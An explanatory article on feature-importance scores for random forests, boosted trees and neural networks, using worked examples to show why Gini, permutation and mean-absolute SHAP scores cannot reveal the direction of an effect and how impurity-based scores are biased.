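# Feature-importance scores from random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and why they do not show the direction of an effect

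## What is a feature-importance score, and what is the direction of an effect?

A feature-importance score is a number that measures how much a predictive model relies on one of its inputs. Analysts compute these scores for models that are too complicated to read directly, such as a forest of several hundred decision trees, and usually publish them as a ranking, with age first and blood pressure second, for example. The direction of an effect is whether the model's prediction goes up or down when the input goes up. Blood pressure could rank second whether the model predicts higher or lower risk for people with high blood pressure.

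Readers often infer the direction of an effect from a feature-importance ranking, even though the ranking doesn't show it. According to *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020), practitioners routinely confuse a feature's importance with its effect on the outcome, and have probably made medical and business decisions based on faulty information as a result. Some health researchers have warned against this in their own papers, including Weng, Vaz and colleagues in *Prediction of premature all-cause mortality* (2019).

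### Risk models

A risk model uses facts about a person, such as age, smoking status and systolic blood pressure, to predict the probability of an outcome, such as dying within ten years. The facts are the model's features, and the probability is the person's predicted risk. Weng and colleagues' models used up to 60 features, recorded for about half a million British volunteers. "Feature" is the machine-learning term for what epidemiologists call a predictor, and many papers use the term "variable importance" instead of "feature importance".

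An analyst fits a model using records of people whose outcomes are already known. A training procedure adjusts the model so that its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. A loss function measures the remaining mismatch, so a lower loss means better predictions.

The simplest model in wide use is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a number called a coefficient, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

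predicted risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ)))

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features, b₁ to bₚ are their coefficients and b₀ is a constant.

A decision tree sorts patients by yes-or-no questions. The first question might separate patients over 60 from the rest, and a later one might separate smokers from non-smokers. Each path ends in a leaf, where the predicted risk is the share of training patients in that leaf who had the event. The training procedure chooses each question, or split, by searching features and cut-off values for one that separates patients who had the event from those who did not.

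Single trees tend to fit their training data too closely and do badly on new patients. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees, each from a random part of the data, and averaging their predictions. *Machine Learning Methods in Clinical Flow Cytometry* (2025) calls it surprising that individually weak trees can together make such a strong predictor. Boosting also combines many small trees, but it grows them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The final prediction comes from the sum of all the trees' predictions.

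A neural network with one hidden layer puts a row of intermediate quantities, called hidden nodes, between the features and the output. Each hidden node takes a weighted sum of the features and bends it with a non-linear function g. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden nodes, squeezed between 0 and 1 by a function s. Leaving out constants:

hₖ = g(w₁ₖx₁ + … + wₚₖxₚ)

predicted risk = s(v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ)

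In a logistic regression, smoking has one coefficient, which can be read directly from the model. In a random forest, smoking may appear in hundreds of splits, near the top of some trees and only among the over-60s in others. In a neural network with 50 hidden nodes, it has 50 outgoing weights, probably some positive and some negative, and each hidden node's value is multiplied by another weight before it reaches the output. An importance score summarizes all these splits or weights as one number per feature.

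### What an importance score measures

The most explicit definition of importance is based on accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a feature as its expected loss after the feature is scrambled, divided by its expected loss on ordinary data. Scrambling keeps the usual spread of the feature's values but removes their information about the outcome. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. Many scores use the difference between the two losses instead. Others are computed from the model's internals rather than its loss on fresh data, for example from the improvement produced by splits on the feature during training, or from the size of the connection weights.

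Different feature-importance methods measure different quantities, so they can rank the same features differently. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days. They then scored each feature in two ways, by shuffling its values and by retraining the forest without it. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records made the top six both times, but in a different order. A score for the importance of temperature can therefore be interpreted only if the analyst names the method.

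A feature-importance score also describes only the model it was computed from. Fisher and colleagues point out that several models can predict about equally well while relying on different features, so a low score for cholesterol may mean only that the model uses other features that carry the same information. A high score is not evidence that the feature causes the outcome, as Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) state in *xplainfi*, a software package for computing importance scores. Direction, as defined below, also describes a model's predictions. If a model predicts lower risk for people who exercise more, that does not establish that taking up exercise would protect anyone.

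All the scores so far are global, meaning they describe the whole model, while a local score describes one prediction. Whitmore, George and Hudson (2018) point out in *Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances* that a feature with a high global score may matter little for a given case, and may count towards a class in one case and against it in another.

### Why a coefficient has something that a score lacks

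A regression coefficient has a size and a sign. In logistic regression, the effect is easiest to interpret using the odds, which are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(b), where b is the feature's coefficient, as Christoph Molnar derives in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*. The odds therefore go up if b is positive and down if it is negative.

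*Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model* (2026) presents a model of the risk of blood clots after brain surgery that has both positive and negative coefficients. The coefficient for patients whom anesthetists graded as more seriously ill before the operation is +0.715, which about doubles their odds of a clot compared with other patients. The coefficient for the level of magnesium in the blood is −0.511 for each standard deviation (a unit of typical spread), which multiplies the odds by 0.60. A negative coefficient and an odds multiplier below 1 both mean that higher values of the feature lower the predicted risk.

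Importance scores have no plus or minus sign to show direction, even when an analyst computes them from a regression. In *Machine learning v. traditional regression models predicting treatment outcomes for binge-eating disorder*, Forrest, Ivezaj and Grilo (2023) needed regression scores that they could compare with those of a random forest. They divided each regression coefficient by its standard error (a measure of its statistical uncertainty) and took the absolute value, so coefficients with ratios of −3 and +3 receive the same score. They noted that importance calculations do not identify direction and reported the signed coefficients separately, which they could not do for the random forest because it has no coefficients.

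### Direction, and how it depends on coding

Direction is the sign of the change in predicted risk when one feature rises and the others stay fixed. For a feature with the values 0 and 1, and a model f, it is

direction = sign of [ f(1, other features) − f(0, other features) ]

For a numerical feature such as age, the comparison is between a higher value and a lower one. Some features have no single direction, because the sign of the effect differs between patients or between low and high values of the feature.

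The direction of an effect is defined with the other features held fixed, and this condition matters. Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, illustrate this with simulated data on 200 adults. In a regression of weight on sex alone, men are 12.7 kg heavier than women on average. When height is added to the model, the difference between a man and a woman of the same height is 9.8 kg. The remaining 2.9 kg or so arose because men in the data are taller on average. The second comparison matches the definition of direction because it holds height fixed, although in this example adding height changes only the size of the difference, not its sign.

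Direction also depends on which category gets the value 1. Sidebotham and Jones coded women as 0 and men as 1 and obtained

expected weight = 71.4 + 12.7 × sex

They add that the order of the categories is arbitrary. If men are coded as 0 and women as 1, the same data give 84.1 − 12.7 × sex. The sign of the coefficient flips, although every prediction stays the same. A statement such as "smoking status has a positive effect" is therefore incomplete until the reader knows whether 1 stands for smoker or non-smoker.

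Changing how the outcome is coded can also reverse the sign of an effect. A feature that raises the predicted probability of death lowers the predicted probability of survival by the same amount. In the binge-eating trial, weight bias internalization, the degree to which people have absorbed negative beliefs about being overweight, was among the strongest predictors of both abstinence from binge eating and severity of eating-disorder symptoms. Its coefficients for the two outcomes had opposite signs. Patients with more of it were less likely to achieve abstinence and had worse symptoms after treatment. Someone who saw only the two rankings would find the feature near the top of each, but would not learn that it predicted a worse result for the patient in both cases.

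### One hundred patients

In a small invented data set, 30 of 100 patients have a heart attack within ten years. The records contain two features, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Feature | Events among patients coded 1 | Events among patients coded 0 | Difference in event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) | +33 points |
| Exercise | 4 of 40 (10%) | 26 of 60 (43%) | −33 points |

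Suppose a model uses only smoking and predicts each group's event rate. Its predicted risk is 50% for smokers and 17% for non-smokers, so the direction of smoking is positive. A second model uses only exercise, and its predicted risk is 10% for people who exercise and 43% for people who do not, so the direction of exercise is negative. Each model has only one feature, so there are no other features to hold fixed.

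The two rows differ only in direction. Both have 40 patients coded 1, 60 coded 0, 30 events in total, and a gap of 33 points. Smokers are 20 points above the overall rate of 30%, and exercisers are 20 points below it. If a scoring method gives smoking and exercise the same score, someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which feature goes with more heart attacks.

### Why a sign-invariant score cannot reveal direction

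The general argument uses a mirrored copy of a model. In the smoking example, we swap the codes in the data, so that every 1 in the smoking column becomes a 0 and every 0 becomes a 1. We also swap them inside the model, so that it now gives a 1 the prediction it used to give a 0. (For a numerical feature, we replace each value x with −x.) The mirrored model fits the mirrored data exactly as well as the original model fitted the original data, but its direction for smoking is reversed.

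A score is sign-invariant if it has the same value for the model and for its mirror image. Suppose that a score is sign-invariant, and suppose also that somebody has a rule for reading the direction off it. Write I for the score and r for the rule. Then

direction(original) = r(I(original)) = r(I(mirror)) = direction(mirror) = −direction(original)

Only 0 equals its own negative, so the rule must fail for every feature that has a direction. Converting the score to a rank or a percentage does not help, because a mirrored model would produce the same rank and percentage.

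If the analyst swaps the codes and relabels the column to match, only the names of the categories change. But if the heading still reads "1 = smoker", the mirrored table describes a different population, in which 10 of the 60 smokers and 20 of the 40 non-smokers have the event. Smoking is associated with a lower event rate in this population, yet a sign-invariant score is the same as for the original one.

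This limitation applies only to the score. Anyone with access to the model can enter the same patient twice, once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and see which way smoking moves the prediction. A reader of a ranking may correctly guess that smoking raises risk, but that guess relies on outside knowledge, so the reader cannot do the same for a feature whose effect nobody has an opinion about.

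The direction of the effect has to be reversed in both the model and the data. If it is reversed only in the model, the predictions contradict the data and the model's accuracy changes. Fisher and colleagues describe such a case, in which a model's reliance on a feature can fall below 1 if the model treats the feature and the outcome as positively correlated when they are negatively correlated. Scrambling the feature then improves the predictions. A score below 1 can therefore be a sign that the model has the direction wrong, but the score alone is not enough to tell which direction that is.

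A score's formula shows whether it is sign-invariant. The absence of negative values is not enough, because a score could in principle give low positive numbers to features that lower risk and high ones to features that raise it. SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, gives every feature a signed contribution for every person. The usual global score is the average of the absolute values of those contributions. Mirroring a feature leaves each person's contribution unchanged, so this average cannot change. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the score as "nonnegative and sign-invariant".

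## How does a random forest compute Gini importance, and where is the direction lost?

Gini importance measures how well the splits on a feature separate patients who had the event from patients who did not. Many papers call it mean decrease in impurity (MDI). Training already calculates this separation to choose each split, so the score takes almost no extra computation. *MDI+* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) describes it as arguably the most popular importance score for random forests, and it is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

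The score is sign-invariant because its formula squares the difference between two event rates.

### Impurity, and how much a split reduces it

A node is a point in a tree where a group of patients arrives, either for another split or to stay together as a leaf. The Gini index measures how mixed the group's outcomes are. If a share p of the group had the event,

impurity = 2p(1 − p)

Gini impurity is the probability that two random draws from the group give patients with different outcomes. It is 0 if everybody or nobody had the event, and it peaks at 0.5 if half of them did. Impurity is the same for event rates of p and 1 − p, so groups with event rates of 10% and 90% both have an impurity of 0.18. A low impurity means that the patients' outcomes are alike, whether good or bad.

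A split sends a share w_L of the node's patients to the left and a share w_R to the right, where the event rates are p_L and p_R. The fall in impurity is the node's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of the two new groups:

fall = 2p(1 − p) − w_L × 2p_L(1 − p_L) − w_R × 2p_R(1 − p_R)

The training procedure chooses the split with the largest fall in Gini impurity. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, proves that this fall is never negative and is zero only when the two new groups have the same event rate.

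Judging splits by the number of wrong predictions can miss useful ones. In the invented data set of 100 patients, 30 had a heart attack, so predicting "no heart attack" for everybody is wrong 30 times. After a split on smoking, that prediction is wrong for 10 of the 60 non-smokers, and either prediction is wrong for 20 of the 40 smokers. The total is still 30 errors, although the split has separated a group with a 50% risk from a group with a 17% risk. Louppe gives this as a reason to use the Gini index or a similar measure instead.

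### The square that removes the sign

For a yes-or-no outcome, the fall has a much shorter formula. The event rate before the split is the weighted average of the rates after it:

p = w_L p_L + w_R p_R

If we multiply out the brackets in the formula for the fall, the terms without squares therefore cancel, which leaves

fall = 2(w_L p_L² + w_R p_R² − p²)

Replacing p with the weighted average, and using the fact that w_L and w_R add up to 1, gives

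fall = 2 × w_L × w_R × (p_L − p_R)²

A split scores highly if the event rates on its two sides are far apart and it divides the patients fairly evenly. The score is the same whichever side has the higher rate, because (p_L − p_R)² and (p_R − p_L)² are equal.

The table applies both formulas to smoking and exercise, each with 40 patients coded 1 and 60 coded 0.

| | Smoking | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
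| Impurity before the split | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Event rate and impurity, patients coded 1 | 50%, 0.500 | 10%, 0.180 |
| Event rate and impurity, patients coded 0 | 17%, 0.278 | 43%, 0.491 |
| Weighted average impurity after the split | 0.3667 | 0.3667 |
| Fall in impurity | 0.0533 | 0.0533 |
| Difference in event rate (code 1 minus code 0) | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × difference² | 0.0533 | 0.0533 |

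If a tree consists of only one of these splits, the Gini importance of its feature is 0.0533. Splitting on smoking leaves a very mixed group of smokers, while splitting on exercise leaves a fairly uniform group of people who exercise. But the weighted averages are identical, and so are the scores. The sign of the difference in event rates is still present in the second-to-last row and is lost in the last row.

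The direction is lost in the same way with numerical outcomes, such as blood pressure. The usual impurity measure is then the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Klusowski's *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions* (2021) gives the fall in variance as w_L × w_R × (mean on the left − mean on the right)². For an outcome coded 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), half the Gini index. Louppe points out that the two measures produce the same trees for such outcomes.

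Some forests measure how mixed a group is with entropy instead of Gini impurity. The decrease in entropy has no such simple formula, but swapping the two sides of the split doesn't change it either.

### From one split to a forest

A tree may split on the same feature several times, and a split near the bottom affects few patients. The score therefore weights each fall by the share of all training patients who reach the node:

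importance in one tree = sum, over the splits on the feature, of (share of patients reaching the node × fall at the node)

The forest's score for a feature is the average of the scores from its trees (*A Random Forest Guided Tour*, 2015). A tree that never splits on the feature contributes zero.

The trees differ because each tree uses a different random sample of the patients, and because the algorithm chooses each split from a random selection of the features. Even if age usually gives a better split than smoking, the algorithm still chooses smoking at some nodes where the selection doesn't include age.

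In a second invented example, a feature has opposite effects in different parts of a tree. Of 100 patients, half are over 60, and half of each age group take a drug.

| | Events among patients on the drug | Events among patients not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| 60 or younger | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

Splitting all 100 patients by drug would not reduce the Gini impurity, because 20 of 50 had the event with the drug and 20 of 50 had it without. Splitting them by age separates a group with a 50% event rate from a group with a 30% rate, which reduces the impurity by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The tree therefore splits on age first. It then splits each age group by drug, which reduces the impurity within each group by 0.02. Each group contains half of the patients, so each split contributes 0.01, and the drug's importance is 0.02, the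 same as that of age.

In this tree, the drug raises predicted risk by 20 points for older patients and lowers it by 20 points for younger ones. Both contributions are squares, so they add up instead of canceling out. A drug that raised risk by 20 points in both age groups would also score 0.02.

### The tree as a regression with signed coefficients

A decision tree has no coefficient for smoking, but it makes the same predictions as a linear regression that has one coefficient for each split. Klusowski proves this by turning each split into a new variable, called a stump, and regressing the outcome on all of the tree's stumps. A stump is positive for patients on one side of the split, negative for patients on the other side, and 0 for patients who never reach the node. Its values are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

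For the single split on smoking, the stump is +1.225 for smokers and −0.816 for non-smokers. The exercise stump has the same two values, with the positive one for people who exercise. The two trees are then

predicted risk = 0.30 + 0.163 × smoking stump

predicted risk = 0.30 − 0.163 × exercise stump

Each equation reproduces its feature's two event rates, and its coefficient has the sign of the difference between them. (Klusowski gives the positive value to the side with the lower feature values, which reverses the sign of every coefficient and changes nothing else.)

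Klusowski also proves that a split's squared coefficient equals the fall in variance at that split, weighted by the share of patients who reach it. Here the square is 0.0267 for both features, and doubling it to convert from variance to the Gini index gives 0.0533 again. The stumps in a tree are uncorrelated, so their squared coefficients can be added without double counting. A feature's Gini importance is twice the sum of the squared coefficients for its splits.

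Agarwal and colleagues build on this result to show that Gini importance is proportional to an R², the share of the outcome's variance that a set of predictions accounts for. In their description, the score for one tree takes four steps:

1. Turn every split into a stump.
2. Fit the linear regression of the outcome on all the stumps.
3. For each feature, make partial predictions that use only the stumps that split on it.
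4. Calculate how much of the outcome's variance these partial predictions account for.

The partial predictions in the third step still show the direction, since they are higher for smokers and lower for people who exercise. The direction is lost in the fourth step because R² measures only how close the predictions are to the outcomes. The outcome's variance in the example is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so R² is 0.0267 / 0.21, or about 13%, for both features.

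Gini importance does not show direction even when it is written as a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together that can be positive or negative. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) define a feature's contribution to a patient's prediction as the total change in the average outcome as the patient passes through the splits on that feature. Smoking contributes +20 points for a smoker and −13 points for a non-smoker. They prove that a feature's importance in a tree equals the covariance between these contributions and the outcomes.

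This covariance cannot be negative, because the contributions are calculated from the same outcomes. People who exercise have a contribution of −20 points because they had fewer heart attacks. Higher contributions therefore go with more heart attacks for both smoking and exercise, and each has a covariance of 0.0267.

An analyst who wants the direction can therefore look at the contributions before they are summarized. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified regression to calculate such signed contributions for individual cases, but then ranks the features by absolute value.

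### What the score establishes

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) proves that a tree's feature scores add up to the variance that the tree explains in its training data. Dividing this sum by the outcome's total variance gives the tree's R². If age scores twice as high as cholesterol, the splits on age explain twice as much variance as the splits on cholesterol.

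A positive score therefore shows that the forest used the feature and that its splits separated training patients with different outcomes. It does not show that the splits would work as well on new patients. Even a split on pure noise usually reduces impurity slightly, and no split increases it, so useless features also get positive scores. This biases the rankings, especially in deep trees.

The bias disappears under ideal conditions. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) restates a 2013 result by Louppe and colleagues, who proved that with unlimited data and fully developed trees, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant to the outcome. Li and colleagues note that the proof covers totally randomized trees, in which the feature for each split is chosen at random. It does not cover ordinary forests, which search for the best split and have limited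 data.

### The score for independent features with separate effects

Scornet's main theorems describe the value that Gini importance approaches as the amount of training data grows. They cover numerical outcomes that follow an additive model:

outcome = m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂) + … + m_d(x_d) + noise

Each function m is the contribution of one feature and can have any continuous shape. The model has no interactions, so the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. The features must also be independent of each other and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise must be normally distributed.

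Under these conditions, the score of feature j converges to the variance of mⱼ(xⱼ), the feature's own contribution. Scornet argues that any score meant to divide up the explained variance should give this answer, because there is only one way to divide it when the features are independent and do not interact. Replacing mⱼ with −mⱼ reverses the direction of the effect but leaves the variance unchanged, so even in this simplest case, Gini importance estimates a quantity that contains no direction.

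The linear model is a special case in which each feature contributes its value multiplied by a slope α. A uniform feature has a variance of 1/12, so the score converges to α²/12. Slopes of +6 and −6 both give a score of 3.

We can check the formula by following the splits. Scornet proves that the best split is always in the middle of the remaining range. The first split on the feature separates averages that are α/2 apart, so its fall in variance is ½ × ½ × (α/2)² = α²/16. The next round of splits works on ranges half as wide, and its total fall is a quarter as large. Each later round also adds a quarter of the one before:

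α²/16 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = α²/16 × 4/3 = α²/12

The slope enters as a square from the first split onwards, and three quarters of the final score comes from that split.

Scornet adds that applying a monotone transformation to a feature does not change the limit of its score, if the theorem also holds for features that are not uniformly distributed. A monotone transformation either preserves the order of the values, as taking the logarithm of cholesterol does, or reverses it completely.

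Replacing age with year of birth reverses the order of the records. If the data were all recorded on a single date, a forest could make the same splits with either feature, with the left and right branches exchanged. Predicted risk may rise with age and fall with year of birth, but both features would have the same Gini importance.

The theorems have two limits that matter for risk models. First, Scornet warns against computing the scores from fully grown trees, where each leaf contains one observation. Such trees reproduce the noise in the training data, and their scores add up to the outcome's whole variance, including noise. Second, the theorems do not extend easily to yes-or-no outcomes, because the additive model has no direct equivalent for them. An analyst therefore cannot use α²/12 to convert the Gini importance of smoking into the size of a logistic regression coefficient. The formula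 with the squared difference in event rates does not need these assumptions, so direction is lost whether or not they hold.

### Interactions and correlated features

When features interact, Gini importance no longer has a single correct value to estimate. Scornet shows this with a multiplicative model, which for two features is

outcome = 4α × x₁ × x₂ + noise

The two features are again independent and uniform, and they play identical roles, so a sensible score would be the same for both. But a tree has to split on one of them first. If it splits on x₁ and then splits both halves on x₂, Scornet's formulas give x₁ a fall of α²/4 from the first split and x₂ a total fall of 5α²/16 from the next two. If it starts with x₂ instead, x₁ gets 5α²/16 and x₂ gets α²/4. Both trees divide the data into the same four groups and make the same predictions, yet the score of x₁ differs between them by α²/16.

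The feature that comes second scores higher because the score depends on the square of the gap between the averages that a split separates. The first split separates averages that are α apart. The effect of x₂ depends on x₁, so the later splits separate averages that are 0.5α apart in one half of the data and 1.5α apart in the other. These gaps also average α, but their squares average 1.25α², compared with α² for the first split.

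Only the sum of the two scores has a definite limit, 7α²/9. Scornet concludes that when features interact, one must average the scores over many trees, some of which split first on x₁ and some on x₂. The averaged scores can then be equal, as the symmetry of the problem requires.

Correlated features cause a similar problem, and the differences between trees can be much larger. Scornet analyzes a model in which two correlated features each have a slope of 1, so they contribute equally to the outcome. Their combined score converges to the variance of x₁ + x₂, but each feature's share depends on the tree. If their correlation is 0.75, the combined score is about 0.292. A tree that splits on x₁ first can give 0.271 to x₁ and only 0.021 to x₂, a ratio of 13 to 1, and another tree can give the reverse.

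Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider the extreme case of two identical features, such as age recorded in two columns. Every split on one column has an equally good counterpart on the other, so the software has to break the tie. In a forest, both columns can end up with positive scores, even though the second adds no information once the first is known. The paper also compares what it means for a feature to be irrelevant under 14 feature-analysis methods, and lists the answer for Gini importance as "Unclear". *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes the practical result, that correlated features can partly hide the importance of a feature that matters.

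Correlation also makes the scores depend on whether two features have effects in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.75, the variance of x₁ + x₂ is seven times the variance of x₁ − x₂. Two positively correlated features therefore account for much more variance together when their slopes have the same sign than when they have opposite signs. An analyst who knew the correlation and the sizes of the slopes might be able to tell from the features' combined score whether the slopes have the same sign.

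This would still not show whether either feature raises or lowers the outcome, because two negative slopes give the same variance as two positive ones. Reversing the coding of one feature changes the sign of both its slope and its correlation with the other feature, so the combined variance stays the same.

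## How well do random-forest scores pick out the features that matter?

Gini importance can rank features badly when some have many more possible values than others, mainly because it scores each split on the same patients used to choose that split. Scoring the splits on other patients removes most of the problem. Permutation importance, the other standard score for random forests, also uses other patients, but it can mislead when features are correlated.

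### Why Gini importance favors features with many possible splits

Some features give the training procedure many more possible splits than others. A feature with two categories, such as smoking status, offers only one split. Four unordered categories, such as blood groups, can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and 20 categories in 524,287 ways. A numerical feature can be split between any two neighboring values.

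The more splits the procedure tries, the more likely one of them is to separate the training patients well by luck. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare this to running many statistical tests. The fall in impurity from a lucky split then counts toward the feature's Gini importance.

A simulation study measured how a feature's type and number of categories affect its Gini importance. It used 120 simulated cases with five features. One feature was numerical, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one experiment the outcome was a coin toss, so all five features should have scored about the same. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance was strongly biased toward the numerical feature and those with many categories. In another experiment, the two-category feature did affect the outcome, which had a 30% probability in one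 category and 70% in the other. The feature's average Gini importance was only slightly higher than in the coin-toss experiment, and the score failed to identify it as important.

In *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Loecher (2020) trained a forest on records of the Titanic's passengers, using sex, age, ticket class and passenger ID number. Gini importance ranked the ID number third, ahead of ticket class, and shuffling the ID numbers did not change this. Every passenger has a different ID number, so a tree can split the passengers at almost any point in the list, whereas three ticket classes offer at most three splits. Permutation importance ranked the ID number last.

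Risk models often mix yes-or-no features with numerical ones, and this can distort their importance scores. Zhou and Hooker (2020) warn in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* that sex may rank below age simply because age has more possible values.

### Why deep trees give credit to noise

A split on an irrelevant feature still earns a little credit, because the event rates on its two sides differ by chance. If the split is random, the fall in impurity averages about the node's impurity divided by the number of patients in the node. The score weights this fall by the share of all patients who reach the node, so the size of the node cancels out:

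average credit for a random split ≈ impurity of the node / number of training patients

In the example with 100 patients, the impurity at the top of the tree is 0.42, so a random split there adds about 0.004 to a feature's score. Thirteen such splits would add roughly as much as the split on smoking, which scored 0.0533. A deep tree has many more splits near the bottom than near the top, and each lower split can add about as much as a random split at the top. Searching for the best cut instead of splitting at random raises the score further.

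Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on this effect. The expected total score of all irrelevant features in a tree is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where n is the number of cases, p the number of features, d the maximum depth of the tree, m the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf, and C a constant. Larger leaves therefore reduce the credit that noise can earn. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of each other and of the relevant ones.

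Zhou and Hooker show how far this can distort a ranking. They simulated 1,000 cases with ten features, of which only a two-valued one affected the outcome (55% against 45%). The other nine had between 3 and 11 values. Gini importance gave the informative feature an average rank of 4.1 with trees of depth 3, and 10.0, or last place, with trees of depth 10.

### Corrections that use held-out patients

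Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the patients. These out-of-bag patients can be used to test the tree's splits.

It is not enough to recalculate the Gini formula on the out-of-bag patients. The formula would square the difference between their event rates too, so chance differences would still earn credit. Zhou and Hooker instead combine the event rate p among a node's training patients with the rate p′ among its held-out patients:

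held-out impurity = 1 − p × p′ − (1 − p)(1 − p′)

If the held-out patients divide between the two sides of the split in the same proportions as the training patients, the fall in this impurity simplifies to

held-out fall = 2 × w_L × w_R × (p_L − p_R) × (p′_L − p′_R)

The squared difference is now a product of two differences, one from the training patients and one from the held-out patients. A useful split separates both groups in the same way, so the product is positive. For an irrelevant feature, the held-out difference averages zero whatever the training difference was. Zhou and Hooker prove that the feature's score then also averages zero, provided the feature is unrelated to the outcome in every region a tree could isolate.

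The table extends the smoking and exercise example with invented held-out results and a coin toss recorded for each patient. For each of the three features, 40% of patients are coded 1.

| Feature | Difference in event rate, training | Difference in event rate, held out | Ordinary Gini score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | +33 points | +25 points | 0.0533 | 0.0400 |
| Exercise | −33 points | −25 points | 0.0533 | 0.0400 |
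| Coin toss | +10 points | −4 points | 0.0048 | −0.0019 |

The correction removes the credit for the coin toss, but the corrected score still does not show the direction of an effect. Reversing a feature's coding changes the sign of both differences, so their product stays the same.

Li and colleagues reached a similar correction from their covariance formula. They calculate the covariance between each feature's contributions from the training patients and the outcomes of the out-of-bag patients. When a split divides the two groups in the same proportions, its score is half of Zhou and Hooker's product, so it's not surprising that the two methods performed similarly in tests. Unlike Zhou and Hooker, Li and colleagues do not prove that their score averages zero for irrelevant features.

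*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a fast version of an older correction, which estimates the bias from uninformative copies of the features and subtracts it. Strobl and colleagues recommend a program called cforest, which chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for how many categories each feature has. They also advise drawing each tree's patients without replacement, because samples that contain some patients two or three times exaggerate chance associations.

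Li and colleagues compared these methods in two settings where they knew which features were relevant. One used simulated data with 50 features, five of them relevant. The other used real measurements of 80 molecules along the fruit-fly genome, with an outcome that the researchers generated from five of those molecules. The table shows the results for yes-or-no outcomes and fully grown trees. Each number is the chance that a relevant feature scores higher than an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

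| Score | Simulated data | Genomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gini importance | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Gini formula recalculated on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Nembrini and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Permutation importance from cforest | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Ordinary Gini importance did far worse than guessing on the simulated data. The relevant features had few possible values, which is the hardest case for Gini importance. Permutation importance also did badly. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak forests, which predicted so poorly that shuffling a relevant feature could lower their accuracy only slightly.

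The corrections also help with real outcomes. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to census data and trained forests to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third by ordinary Gini importance but was close to zero on three corrected scores.

Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, finds that SHAP values share Gini importance's bias from the training data. Even with an unbiased score, the analyst has to choose a cutoff, and with hundreds of features some useless ones will score well by chance. *ShadowVIMP* (2026) selects features with a permutation-based method that controls for the number of tests.

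### Permutation importance, step by step

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one feature is scrambled, and it works for any model. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, describe the procedure, which needs no retraining:

1. Measure the model's error on patients it did not train on.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each patient receives the value of a randomly chosen patient.
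3. Run the same model on the altered data and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one. The difference is the feature's score.
5. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

Random forests usually do this separately for each tree, using that tree's out-of-bag patients, and average the results. The score depends on the random shuffle, so Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with different random seeds.

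The smoking example is small enough to calculate by hand, using the original 100 patients and squared error. The model predicts a risk of 1/2 for the 40 smokers and 1/6 for the 60 non-smokers. Its average squared error is

0.4 × (1/2 × 1/2) + 0.6 × (1/6 × 5/6) = 0.1833

After shuffling, every patient has a 40% chance of receiving the prediction for a smoker, whether or not they had a heart attack. The expected squared error is then 0.5167 for the 30 patients who had one and 0.1167 for the other 70, an average of 0.2367 over all 100 patients. The score is this average minus the error before shuffling, or 0.2367 − 0.1833 = 0.0533.

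For the exercise model, the predictions are 1/10 and 26/60, and the original error is

0.4 × (1/10 × 9/10) + 0.6 × (26/60 × 34/60) = 0.1833

The expected error after shuffling is again 0.2367, so exercise also scores 0.0533.

A shortcut shows why the scores match. A shuffled patient has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 of receiving a different code, and a different code moves the prediction by one third, up or down. The average squared change is 0.48 × (1/3)² = 0.0533. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general version for linear regression. Measured on the training data, the expected rise in average squared error is

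2 × coefficient² × variance of the feature

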